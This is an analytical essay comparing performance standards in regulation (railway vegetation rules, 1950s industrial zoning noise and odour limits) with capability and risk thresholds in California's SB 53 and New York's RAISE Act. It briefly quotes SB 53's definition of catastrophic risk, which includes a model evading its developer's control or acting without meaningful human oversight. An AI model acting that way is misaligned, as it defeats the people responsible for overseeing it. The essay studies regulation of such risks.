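# Performance standards a regulator cannot measure, and whether AI capability and risk thresholds share the problem

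## What a performance standard requires of the regulator

A performance standard is a legal rule that sets a required result and lets the regulated party choose how to achieve it. The usual textbook example is a limit on factory emissions. The firm must keep its pollution below a stated level, but it can choose whether to fit a filter, buy cleaner fuel or change its process. Governments have adopted such rules for air and water quality, buildings, food, pipelines, nuclear power plants and worker safety, among other things. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes a performance standard as having a threshold of acceptable performance and a means of verifying that a firm has met it.

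To enforce a performance standard, a regulator must be able to tell whether it has been met. An inspector who cannot tell whether a factory's chimney emissions exceed the limit has no sound basis for refusing the factory a permit, fining it, or certifying that it complies. Some AI rules now raise the same problem, because they depend on what a model can do or how much harm it might cause, and the methods for assessing this are still immature.

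### Results, actions and plans

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sort rules by the stage at which they intervene in a firm's work: planning, acting or output. Output covers everything the work produces, including pollution and accidents. Weeds beside a railway line are an example, since they can catch fire or hide a signal.

A performance standard applies to the output. For example, a railway must keep plants from hiding its signals, but it can choose whether to use mowing, weedkiller or grazing. To check compliance, an inspector has to go and see whether a driver could read the signals.

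A prescriptive standard (also called a design or technology-based standard) specifies the action that the regulated party must take. For example, it might require a railway to mow a strip ten feet wide every four weeks from April to October. The inspector checks the strip and the mowing log, and doesn't have to judge whether anyone can see the signals. This makes inspection easy, but a railway can comply fully while a tree just outside the strip hides a signal.

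Management-based regulation applies to the railway's planning. The railway must survey its line, work out where growth could become dangerous, and write and follow a plan for dealing with it. The inspector reads the plan and compares it with the railway's records. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach can work well where firms differ widely and their outputs are hard to monitor.

Some people call a rule "performance-based" when it is management-based, as Coglianese (2019) noted in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation of a National Academies study to advisers of the US pipeline regulator. The confusion matters because a duty to have a plan for weeds requires different evidence from a duty to keep signals visible.

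### Loose and tight specification

Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing types of performance standards comes from a workshop that Harvard's Kennedy School held in Washington in May 2002, with officials from a dozen government agencies and researchers from economics, engineering, law and political science. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) records the views of the workshop's experienced participants. None of them reported a test comparing one kind of rule with another.

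Their railway example contrasts two ways of writing the same performance standard. The loosely specified version requires the railway to control vegetation so that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while the tightly specified version requires that vegetation "remains at least three feet away" from the track. Both leave the method to the railway. A regulator can check the three-foot version with just a tape measure, but to apply the loose one, someone must decide how much foliage in front of a signal counts as obstruction. The federal rule in force, which FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.213.37 Vegetation* reproduces, is loosely specified. Plants must not obstruct the view of signs and signals, interfere with employees' normal trackside duties or stop them inspecting moving equipment from their posts.

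A tightly worded standard can set a number that is wrong for a particular place. On a curve, a bush thirty feet from the rails might hide a signal, and a rule requiring three feet of clearance would not remove it. A loosely worded standard covers the curve but gives the official a good deal of discretion. According to Coglianese and colleagues, inspectors used to checklists dislike having to make judgements, and firms dislike depending on them.

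The loosest performance standards do little more than state a goal. An author writing for the Mercatus Center recalls often hearing at the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe". *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, similarly offers "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle. Few people would object to either statement, but neither indicates how an inspector would find a violation.

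Performance standards also vary in how much freedom of method they leave the firm. A rule about how well one pump in an industrial process must perform is formally a performance standard, but it may leave the firm almost nothing to decide. The same happens when a rule sets a broad safety level for a nuclear plant but the regulator requires a particular computer model to show that the plant meets it. Participants at the workshop therefore preferred to treat performance and prescriptive standards as two ends of a spectrum.

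### Narrow targets and ultimate goals

Governments usually regulate to achieve some large social aim, such as cleaner rivers or fewer deaths in air crashes. A standard can state that aim directly or state a narrower target that helps bring it about. Coglianese and colleagues give water quality as an example of an ultimate goal, and a limit on what one factory discharges as a narrow target that serves it. In their aviation example, the ultimate goal is preventing injuries from crashes, and the narrow target is enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly.

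Performance against a narrow target is generally easier to measure and to attribute to one firm. Forty factories and a hundred farms may all pollute the same river, but each discharge pipe has an owner. However, a narrow target requires the regulator to know how the target relates to the goal. To set the best emissions limit, officials need to know how much illness each level of emissions causes, and the workshop's participants pointed out that officials sometimes understand this poorly.

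A firm can also meet a narrow standard without achieving the regulator's goal. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese's article in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of American rules requiring medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but adults also found the containers hard to open. Once they got aspirin bottles open, many left them that way, which increased the risk of poisoning. The measurement was sound, since the containers did resist children, but regulators took years to write a standard that covered adults as well. Deliberate evasion is a separate danger, and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions is the best-known example.

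### Measured and predicted results

Regulators can check some performance standards by measurement, as when a monitor in a smokestack records emissions continuously and the regulator compares the readings with the limit. Other standards require prediction. Engineers may, for example, simulate how a nuclear plant would behave in an accident. Workshop participants thought performance standards worked well when performance could be measured, and saw much more difficulty when it had to be predicted.

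The kind of standard a regulator can use depends heavily on how often the harm occurs. Factory pollution happens every day, so there is plenty to measure. Reactor meltdowns, oil tanker spills and catastrophic fires are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule allows a plant a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and that a plant's yearly chance stays constant. A plant exactly at the limit has a 99.6 per cent chance of running for forty years without an accident. A plant ten times as dangerous has a 96 per cent chance, and one a hundred times as dangerous still has about a 67 per cent chance. Pooling the records of many plants helps, if the plants really are similar.

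Regulators use models to predict performance they cannot measure, and Coglianese and colleagues list what can go wrong. Rare events have too many contributing causes for anyone to simulate every combination. Modellers have to assume how people will behave, for example when they hear a fire alarm, and choose values that are partly moral, such as the highest acceptable temperature in a burning building. A sound prediction may no longer hold if the building decays or its use changes. One participant also worried about "legitimate self-delusion", meaning that a firm may interpret its own model and data in a way that makes its plans look safe, without intending to deceive.

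Several participants still defended the models. They argued that agencies have to make decisions under uncertainty with or without formal methods, and that a systematic estimate at least makes the assumptions visible. That seems right, but it is a stronger reason for using a model to inform a decision than for treating its output as proof that a firm has complied.

A regulator can also watch for warning signs. A reactor shutdown is not dangerous in itself, but a plant that shuts down often may have problems, so the regulator can count shutdowns and step in early. The count is a real measurement, but somebody again has to estimate how it relates to the chance of a meltdown.

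### Before permission and during operation

A regulator needs to know about compliance when deciding whether a firm may start and again while the firm operates. Before the firm starts, there is no result to measure. The official has to infer how a proposed factory will perform from other evidence, such as a computer model, a prototype on a test bench or the record of a similar factory in another town. Better instruments can improve this inference, but they cannot remove the need for it until the factory is running.

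The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) openly accepts this for air pollution. Its *Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2019) states that the effects of sources that do not yet exist "can only be determined through modeling". Gaussian plume models, a common type, assume that emissions and weather are constant over each time step, typically an hour, and that pollution spreads around the centre of the plume in a bell-shaped curve. They estimate concentrations at points on the ground, which officials use to decide on permits and emissions limits. EPA distinguishes reducible errors, such as those from poor input data or poor physics, from errors that will remain because the model lacks information about some conditions, such as turbulence. It adds that terrain and sources vary too much for a modelling "cookbook", so analysts must also use their judgement.

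Ground Based Space Matters' *Demonstrating Compliance with a Performance Standard* (2017) illustrates the applicant's problem with a made-up example about time machines. A prescriptive rule might require six ounces of dilithium crystals for every fifty pounds of weight, while a performance standard would require enough power to bring all the occupants back to the present. An inspector can weigh the crystals before departure, but nobody can check at that point whether the occupants will return. The builder therefore needs to know in advance what demonstration the regulator will accept. A standard that doesn't specify this is incomplete, which matters to honest firms as much as to dishonest ones.

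Once a firm is operating, a regulator can measure its performance, though not always easily. EPA considers air monitoring rarely sufficient to show what one source contributes, even for existing factories, because the monitors cover too few places and times. The Federal Railroad Administration (1998) faced a different obstacle when it revised its track safety rules. The railways' trade association asked for performance standards under which inspectors would not cite certain defects as long as the track was performing safely. The agency objected that some railways would be less vigilant than others, and that a dangerous defect might be discovered only when the track failed and a train derailed. A working group of railways, unions and the agency had already rejected the request.

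The same rulemaking shows how a measuring instrument can make a performance standard possible. From 1985 through 1995, railways reported 2,232 derailments in which defective ties or fasteners had let the rails spread apart. Inspectors judged ties mostly by eye, and their judgements varied. In many of these derailments, the rails were a legal distance apart until a train pushed them hard sideways. The Federal Railroad Administration and the industry developed a system for measuring how well track resists spreading. In 1993 the agency let one railway, CSX, try a performance standard based on this system on nearly 500 miles of track, in place of the existing tie and fastener requirements. By 1998 the agency considered the technology more consistent than visual inspection and ready for use, but it had not yet decided what rule to base on it.

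When a regulator still cannot measure performance, a lot depends on who bears the burden of proof. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists this burden as one of the ways performance standards differ. Doubt helps the firm if the regulator must prove a breach, but it can stop the project if the firm must prove compliance.

### Why governments prefer performance standards

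The argument for performance standards is mostly economic. A firm knows its own plant better than an official does, so if it can choose the method, it will look for the cheapest one that reaches the required level. It can also adopt a new technology without waiting for someone to amend the rule. US presidents of both parties have found this persuasive. Clinton issued an executive order, which Bush retained, directing agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* reports that Obama repeated the instruction in a 2011 order.

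Several participants in the 2002 workshop thought performance standards preferable in the vast majority of situations, but they and others recognised that there was little empirical support for this. Fifteen years later Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural", and the National Academies committee, whose findings he presented in 2019, again noted a lack of systematic evidence about the merits of different kinds of rule. Performance standards may also save less money than expected. A small firm may prefer an instruction to the expense of finding its own solution, and May treats the cost to government as uncertain because accurate monitoring can be expensive, sometimes prohibitively so.

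None of this shows that prescriptive standards work better. Participants pointed out that a required piece of equipment can give the appearance of safety even though nobody may have checked how much protection it provides.

### Evaluations and thresholds in AI

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give a model fifty programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. The count measures only how that model did on those fifty programs under those conditions. Anyone who uses it to say what the model will do for thousands of users, some of them hostile, is making a prediction.

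A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra duties or limits apply to a model. One possible threshold is the ability to materially help a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon. A developer whose model reached that level might have to guard the model's files more closely or hold back its release. This is a narrow target in the workshop's sense, because the ability is one link in the chain leading to the attack that the rule exists to prevent. It is also loosely specified, because someone has to decide how much help is "material", just as someone has to decide when a bush obstructs a signal.

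A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which an activity is unacceptable. For example, a regulator might refuse any release with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths (an invented figure). Such a threshold is much closer to the ultimate goal than a capability threshold is. To apply it, an assessor would have to estimate what the model can do, who would try to misuse it, and how often safeguards would stop them. With a limit that low, even decades without a disaster would not show that the developer had complied.

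## Industrial zoning: limits that towns could not measure

In the 1950s, American planners proposed that towns admit any factory whose noise, smoke and smell stayed within fixed limits. Several towns passed such limits into law before anyone had a practical way to measure some of the things they limited.

### From lists of industries to limits on nuisance

A zoning ordinance is a local law that divides a town into districts and controls what people may build in each. Until the 1950s, ordinances mostly sorted factories by name. Watchmaking went into the "light" industrial district and blast furnaces into the "heavy" one, but planners could not agree where light ended and heavy began. *Performance Standards in Industrial Zoning* (O'Harrow, 1951) described places where a laundry with up to five employees could open in a business district, but a sixth employee made it an industry and kept it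 out. Nearly every ordinance also had a clause allowing any other use that was "not objectionable" because of dust, odour, noise or vibration, and an official had to decide what was objectionable.

Dennis O'Harrow of the American Society of Planning Officials proposed performance standards for industrial zoning at the society's 1951 conference. He took the term "performance standard" from building codes. The codes had once required the wall between two buildings to be brick or stone, then specified its construction and thickness, and finally accepted any wall that could hold back a laboratory fire reaching 2,000°F in two hours. O'Harrow wanted zoning to develop in the same way. Instead of listing industries by name, a town would set limits on their effects and admit any factory that met the limits. Officials would check compliance by "definite measurements, taken by standardized methods with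 standardized instruments".

He then considered how well anyone could measure each of eleven effects of industry. Smoke was the easiest to measure. Inspectors already compared it with the Ringelmann chart, a card with five patterns that look like shades of grey from a distance, from No. 1 (20 per cent density) to No. 5 (solid black). The model smoke ordinance banned smoke that was No. 2 or darker. Sewage was also easy to estimate, even before a factory existed. Engineers knew that slaughtering one hog produced as much waste as 2.43 people, so they could calculate that a slaughterhouse killing 1,000 hogs a day would burden the sewers as much as 2,430 people.

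"You just can't measure odor," O'Harrow told the conference. Researchers had found the faintest detectable concentration of many substances, but their lists included only one of the compounds behind the smell of a fish-processing plant. He suggested that industries known for bad smells should submit detailed plans to prove that they would eliminate them. Officials would then have to judge plans, a practice O'Harrow wanted to move away from. He expected this to be temporary, and thought a committee could produce recommendations within a year that would revolutionise industrial zoning.

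### The limits in eleven ordinances

Four years later, the American Society of Planning Officials' *Industrial Zoning Standards* (1955) compared eleven ordinances, seven of them adopted and four only proposed. Towns had almost no experience of administering them, so the study is an informed reading of the texts and not a record of results. It listed five practical questions that people were asking about the idea:

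1. What limits are reasonable?
2. How can anyone tell, before a plant is built, whether it will comply?
3. Can an ordinary building inspector learn to take the measurements?
4. What should a town do about a plant that complied at first and later breaks the limits?
5. What should it do about existing plants that already exceed them?

For noise, it was hard even to decide what limits were reasonable. Ten of the ordinances set numerical noise limits, and three of those used the sone, a unit of perceived loudness. Parsippany-Troy Hills Township in New Jersey allowed 20 sones in one industrial district and 40, which sounds twice as loud, in the other. The society considered the sone a reasonably accurate guide to annoyance, but no instrument measured it directly, so a building inspector could not read it off a meter. A specialist could calculate it from readings in several bands of pitch.

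The other seven ordinances used decibels, which a meter can read. But decibels measure sound pressure, and a high-pitched noise is more annoying than a low-pitched one at the same pressure. One ordinance allowed 85 decibels. According to the society, people could probably bear that at low pitches, but would find it "practically insufferable" at high ones. It called a single decibel figure "meaningless under strict interpretation" if the ordinance did not mention bands of pitch, the type of instrument or how the instrument should weight different pitches. The unit that tracked annoyance had no instrument, so a town that wanted a limit it could measure had to use one that tracked annoyance badly.

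To address this problem, Chicago appropriated $12,000 for research in 1954 and hired the Armour Research Foundation to develop its standards. The resulting proposal set a separate limit for each of eight frequency bands. At the edge of a residential district, the limits ranged from 72 decibels in the lowest band to 32 in the highest. Clarkstown, New York, hired acoustical consultants and developed similar standards. The society considered these two noise standards the most scientific so far, and practical for a large city with trained technicians or a smaller one willing to use consultants.

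Other towns wrote technical rules without enough technical help. Albuquerque mistakenly limited dust to 0.3 grams per cubic foot of flue gas instead of 0.3 grains, which allowed about fifteen times the usual amount. Another ordinance let noise exceed its limit by "ten per cent". On a limit of 60 decibels, that could mean 66, or about double the sound pressure. The society pointed out the mistake but wrongly put the increase at about 400 per cent.

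### Bans in place of numbers

Where drafters could not find a suitable unit or number, they sometimes banned the effect outright. This worked well enough for glare. Warren Township, Michigan, required firms to weld out of sight of anyone outside the property, and an inspector could check that from the street.

Bans were less satisfactory for smells and gases. Anne Arundel County, Maryland, allowed "no objectionable odors" beyond the factory's land, which brought back the word O'Harrow had wanted to remove. Clarkstown referred instead to a published table of the concentrations at which people start to smell various substances. The table gave six figures for pyridine, and the highest was about 31,000 times the lowest. For toxic gases, the society recommended a complete ban because so little was known. The available safety limits were for workers exposed eight hours a day, five days a week,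 and nobody had set one for neighbours who breathed the air all the time. But the society recognised that factories could hardly avoid emitting some carbon monoxide, and that cars emitted far more.

Clarkstown's draft banned vibration that people could feel for three minutes or more in any hour of the day. The drafters deleted this ban because someone would have to use discretion to decide what was "discernible". They kept a numerical limit taken from research on quarry blasting. The society thought this limit would probably prohibit only blasting, so avoiding discretion meant giving up control of nearly all the vibration that a factory might cause.

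*Overlay Zoning, Performance Standards, and Environmental Protection After Nollan* (Blackwell, 1989) uses a legal distinction that fits these examples. A "precision" standard has a scientifically developed means of measurement and a scientifically accepted level. A standard that lacks either is "primitive", such as a ban on "objectionable" emissions. Courts had upheld both kinds, but Blackwell considered primitive standards more open to arbitrary interpretation by local governments.

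### How a fixed limit became a judgement

Suppose a firm wanted to build a soap factory in Parsippany-Troy Hills in 1955. Nobody could measure the noise or smoke of a factory that did not exist yet, so the township made the applicant prove that it would comply. The firm had to submit plans of the site and buildings, a description of its operations, engineering plans for controlling noise and pollution, and any other evidence that the board of adjustment (the local panel that decided such applications) might require. The noise limit was still a number of sones, but the board issued a certificate once the firm had persuaded it that the factory could and would meet the standards.

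Soap-making was also on the township's list of industries that customarily exceeded the limits, so the board had to hold a public hearing. The American Society of Planning Officials gave two reasons for requiring one. A hearing could reassure neighbours who feared an industry, and it removed the need to ban any industry by name, since the really dirty ones would not be willing to face a hearing "or would not survive one if they did". The second reason reflects badly on a system that was meant to replace official opinion with measurement. Neighbours could object to a clean factory because they disliked the idea of soap-making, and the firm would have no measurement to answer them with. In Clarkstown, the building inspector could send any business to a hearing if he had doubts about it.

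Board members were unlikely to be acoustical engineers, so some places planned to use consultants. Kettering, Ohio, which had 28,000 people, was preparing an ordinance that required complex measurements. Its planner had found research firms in the region that believed they could make them, and the industry applying to move in would pay. The society thought this might work for applications but would be less convenient for routine inspections of operating plants.

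Other cities relied on a certificate. DMJM's *Oxnard Industrial Zoning Study* (1972), a consulting firm's study for a Californian city of about 80,000 people, reported that New York and Chicago granted building permits if a registered engineer or architect certified that the proposed use would meet the standards. This cost the city little, but it depended on every registered engineer understanding performance standards, and critics called it an abdication of responsibility. The City of Darien's *Performance Standards* still require a qualified professional to certify, from the submitted plans, that a project will comply with all of them. The certificate is a prediction, usually by someone working for the applicant, and the city may have no independent way to check it.

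There were no effects to measure until the factory opened. Parsippany-Troy Hills could order a firm to install instruments that recorded continuously, which was probably the best method in any of the eleven ordinances for effects that instruments could record. Elsewhere, the town had to find violations itself. DMJM thought enforcement was "probably beyond the scope and capacity" of a zoning administrator, who would often have to rely on other city departments.

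Even a proven violation might go uncorrected. DMJM described places with no graduated series of notices, warnings and fines, where officials had no proportionate way to respond to a moderate breach. It also reported that plants in violation became "nonconforming uses", the zoning term for activities that do not fit the current rules but may continue, typically because they were there first. A factory with this status could keep operating, exempt from the performance standards.

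Missing measurements thus gave officials more power before a factory opened, because the firm had to convince them and could not simply point to a test result. Once the factory was open, the lack of measurements weakened officials, because the town had to show a violation and often lacked the means. Neither study counted permits or prosecutions, so it is hard to say how often either happened.

### A scrap yard in Chicago

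*International Harvester Co. v. Zoning Board of Appeals* (Illinois Appellate Court, 1963) concerned a permit that a zoning board granted without mentioning its performance standards in the decision. Kedzie Iron & Metal had applied to turn a Chicago coal yard into a scrap yard, in a manufacturing district with standards for noise, vibration, smoke, glare, heat, fire, explosions, dust, odours and toxic matter. The city's planning commissioner had recommended approval provided that the yard could meet all the zoning regulations, "especially those pertaining to performance standards".

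Three neighbouring companies, including the manufacturer International Harvester, objected and eventually won. They told the court that no American court had decided whether an applicant must show in advance that it would meet performance standards. The judges called Chicago's standards "intricate and confusing" and accepted that proof of intended compliance would obviously be difficult, but held that the applicant had to show satisfactorily that it would comply before it received a permit, and keep meeting the standards afterwards or risk a penalty. They also required the board to make findings of fact. The judges would have reversed the permit anyway, because there was no evidence that the public needed a scrap yard there and too little evidence about its effect on property values.

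The ruling stopped the board from ignoring the standards, but it did not make the yard's future noise easier to predict. An applicant could now lose for failing to prove something that was very hard to prove. Chicago's experience also complicates the argument that towns failed for lack of instruments. The city had paid for research and already had trained smoke inspectors, but its board still overlooked the standards. They came back into the decision only because neighbours sued.

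### Four conditions for a measured limit

DMJM was fairly enthusiastic about performance standards in principle and thought that all major cities might adopt them within a few years. Its doubts were about practice. For a standard to work as a control, it said, four conditions had to hold:

1. Someone has established what level is acceptable.
2. Instruments exist that can detect the effect.
3. The amount emitted does not vary so much that any one reading is meaningless.
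4. The regulator can afford the whole arrangement, including staff for regular monitoring and reporting.

These conditions can serve as a checklist for the 1955 ordinances. Smoke limits met all four. Cities had years of experience with acceptable limits, the chart was cheap and easy to use, and the rules allowed for variation. Southfield Township, Michigan, normally allowed nothing darker than No. 1 on the chart but accepted No. 2 for up to four minutes in any half hour. Noise limits in sones failed the second condition, at least for a town that wanted to read the level directly from its instrument. Chicago's limits for each frequency band met that condition, but a small town would have struggled to pay for the technicians. Odour limits failed the first two conditions.

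The checklist applies best to a factory that is already running. To decide on a proposed factory, an official also needs a reliable way to predict its emissions, as engineers could for the sewage from a slaughterhouse. A town that satisfies all four conditions still needs the legal power and the will to act when a reading exceeds the limit.

DMJM also warned that, without proper administration, performance standards would "most likely lessen the protection offered by conventional zoning ordinances". This was a consultant's opinion, and the firm did not compare cities to test it, but the reasoning is clear. A conventional list can keep a tannery away from houses without any measurement. If a town replaces the list with an odour limit that it cannot check, the tannery may move in and stay. The 1955 study similarly warned that one badly written standard could discredit a whole ordinance and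 leave a city with less control over land use than it had before zoning.

DMJM therefore advised Oxnard to wait until neighbouring governments were willing to adopt the same standards and share the cost of monitoring. In the meantime, it recommended simpler rules that existing agencies could check or project engineers could certify. The model ordinance for light manufacturing listed the permitted industries by name and required firms to keep noise inside the building and comply with the county air pollution district's rules. DMJM admitted that officials would have to make "subjective evaluations", but expected the programme to be workable. The proposal was similar to the system O'Harrow had hoped to replace when he gave his speech twenty-one years earlier.

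### Other reasons the limits disappointed

Measurement was only part of the problem, because some neighbours would have opposed certain industries whatever the instruments showed. O'Harrow described people in Detroit fighting a slaughterhouse however clean it was, and thought that districts mixing homes and industry might always have to ban some trades by name. Clarkstown banned cement works, slaughterhouses and others by name, even if they could meet its standards.

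Politics could also affect who had to comply. The American Society of Planning Officials found evidence that some planners were using zoning to bring in controls that their city councils had not accepted. A city without a general smoke law might limit smoke from its factories to No. 2 on the Ringelmann chart while shops and houses could emit solid black smoke.

In other cases the town could measure the factory's noise, but the factory wasn't the main problem. A 1930 survey of New York found factory noise objectionable in only 1 per cent of cases, and later work also found that most of the objectionable noise associated with industry came from traffic. Even a perfect limit on machinery noise would not have reduced the noise of lorries and freight trains. Planners had no traffic limit they could write into an ordinance, so they restricted the size of buildings relative to their sites, hoping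 that less development would mean fewer vehicles. The society called these rules specification standards and admitted that they controlled traffic poorly.

Air pollution also crosses municipal boundaries, so Oxnard could have measured every chimney in the city and still had smog from elsewhere. DMJM was unsure whether counties, regions, states or the federal government should regulate emissions.

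Cost is harder to separate from measurement. A town that cannot afford a sound meter, or someone to operate it, in practice cannot measure noise. Hearings and plan reviews also cost money, but that is a separate problem that a cheaper meter would not solve.

Some of the measurement problems became easier. By 1972 DMJM considered noise measurement techniques relatively sophisticated. Chicago's 1961 ordinance had also regulated odour without a machine, by prohibiting any odour that people could still detect at the edge of the property after diluting one volume of the air with four volumes of clean air. A person still had to judge the smell, but under a fixed procedure, which is much better than asking an official whether it is offensive.

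Specialised agencies also took on work that had been too much for zoning offices. The Illinois Pollution Control Board had its own noise regulations, and International Harvester, which had earlier insisted on performance standards for a scrap yard, asked the board for a variance (an exemption) for the forge shop at its factory in Canton, Illinois. Firms don't usually go through a hearing to escape a limit they think nobody will enforce, so the request is modest evidence that the state's limits mattered.

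### Performance-based planning after the 1970s

Planners later applied the idea to much more than factory nuisances, under the name "performance-based planning". *Performance-Based Planning* (Baker, Sipe and Gleeson, 2006) reviewed local experience in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and found that many governments had used it but few people had evaluated it. Many places that adopted it later abandoned it because it was so burdensome to administer. Those that kept it usually combined it with traditional zoning.

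An earlier American review, *Performance Zoning* (1998), was more favourable. It reviewed twenty-five years of a version that dates from the early 1970s, and concluded that it had not revolutionised planning but was not a failure either. The administrative burden that Baker and colleagues blamed is a broad explanation that covers both monitoring that a town could not afford and the time officials spend considering each proposal on its merits.

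New Zealand's Resource Management Act 1991 took an "effects-based" approach, which judges a land use by its effects rather than its name. Local plans do not seem to have followed this approach very far. When the Ministry for the Environment (2017) commissioned background research for national planning standards, the researchers set out to identify "a small group of 'atypical' effects-based" plans. Manns (2025), in *Hybrid planning systems could unlock opportunities*, uses New Zealand as his example of a prescriptive zoning system despite its effects-based law, though this is one planner's opinion in a trade journal. Neither source shows that measurement problems caused any move away from effects-based planning.

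Queensland, Australia, has used performance-based planning for more than twenty years. *Performance based planning in Queensland* (2016) distinguishes "pure" systems, which rely on numerical standards set in advance, from "hybrid" systems, which combine zones with prescriptive and subjective standards. O'Harrow proposed the pure kind. Hybrid systems are designed to let officials make judgements, so the lack of a measuring instrument is only one reason an applicant may not know what to expect.

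In *Great in Theory, but*, a survey published in 2024, Limb and Feeney found that Queensland planners supported this system in principle but saw considerable challenges in making it work. They describe planning there as conflicted and politicised, and suggest that the choice of regulatory mechanism may matter less than trust, professionalism and open deliberation when governments write the plans. This is plausible where officials must judge whether a building suits its neighbourhood. It is less convincing for factory smoke, because the inspector and the factory owner could both use a printed card to settle whether the chimney was over the limit.

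## What AI rules based on capability or risk say, and who decides when a line is crossed

In the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, the developer of an advanced AI model writes its own capability thresholds, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed one. It doesn't need approval before release comparable to what Parsippany-Troy Hills required in the 1950s, when a firm had to persuade a local board that its proposed factory would meet the township's limits. Officials mostly learn the result of the developer's assessment from documents, sometimes only after the release.

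A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Several large developers published frameworks before any law required one. The three states now require them, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty.

### Triggers and prohibitions

A threshold in these rules can be a trigger, which adds duties for a developer whose model reaches it, or a prohibition, which bars the developer from releasing the model.

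Measurement errors do more harm under a prohibition. When a faulty test puts a harmless model over a threshold, the developer wastes money if the threshold only triggers safeguards, but loses the product if it prohibits the model. A regulator enforcing a prohibition should therefore expect the developer to dispute the test.

None of the three state laws sets a level of capability or risk above which a developer may not release a model. The EU's Code of Practice contains a prohibition, but the developer decides whether it applies. An earlier draft of New York's law went furthest, with a prohibition the state could have asked a court to enforce.

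California and New York also use a much simpler test to decide which firms the law covers. A "frontier" model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue is above $500 million. A firm can find both numbers in its own records, but it then has the harder task of deciding what the model can do.

### The ban that New York dropped

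In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes the bill as a stricter version of the law that California later adopted.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a ban. A 2025 print of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to happen in one of two ways. Either the model helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acted with little human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime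 if a person did it.

The draft put numbers on the severity of the harm but not on its likelihood. It did not define "unreasonable", so a developer that estimated the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 could not have told from the text whether it was allowed to release the model. The developer would have decided first, and if the Attorney General disagreed, she could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, or asked for an injunction.

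A developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and write its safety protocol precisely enough for a third party to check whether the firm had followed it. A second laboratory could have confirmed a score by repeating the test, but someone would still have had to decide whether a model with that score posed an unreasonable risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the act in December 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she did so on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article with one that has no ban on unreasonable risk. Maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later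 ones, and the section on violations no longer mentions injunctions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final act also left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

The change in the text is weak evidence that New York gave up the ban because nobody could measure an unreasonable risk. Cooley describes the final law as closely tracking California's, and wanting the same rules in both states could explain the change just as well.

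### What the three states require instead

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. AGORA, an online archive, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law does not set the thresholds.

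It does define catastrophic risk. The term means a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

1. given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
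2. carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a large developer wants to release a new model in California. It tests the model against the thresholds in its own framework, applies the safeguards the framework calls for, and publishes a report by the day of release. The report must summarise the risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable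 authority within 24 hours.

A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. Because a developer must follow its framework, a promise in it can become a legal prohibition. If a firm's framework rules out releasing any model that passes a certain weapons test and the firm releases one anyway, the Attorney General can sue. But a competitor whose framework promises only to "consider" the test result can release a model that passes without violating its framework.

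This gives a cautious legal department a reason to write loose thresholds. A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not forbid a firm from raising a threshold just after its model has crossed it, though publicity may discourage this. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

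New York's final act copies much of this wording, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject and to report an incident within 72 hours. The act also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That might let New York add detail that California's law lacks, although the legislature did not tell the office to set capability thresholds.

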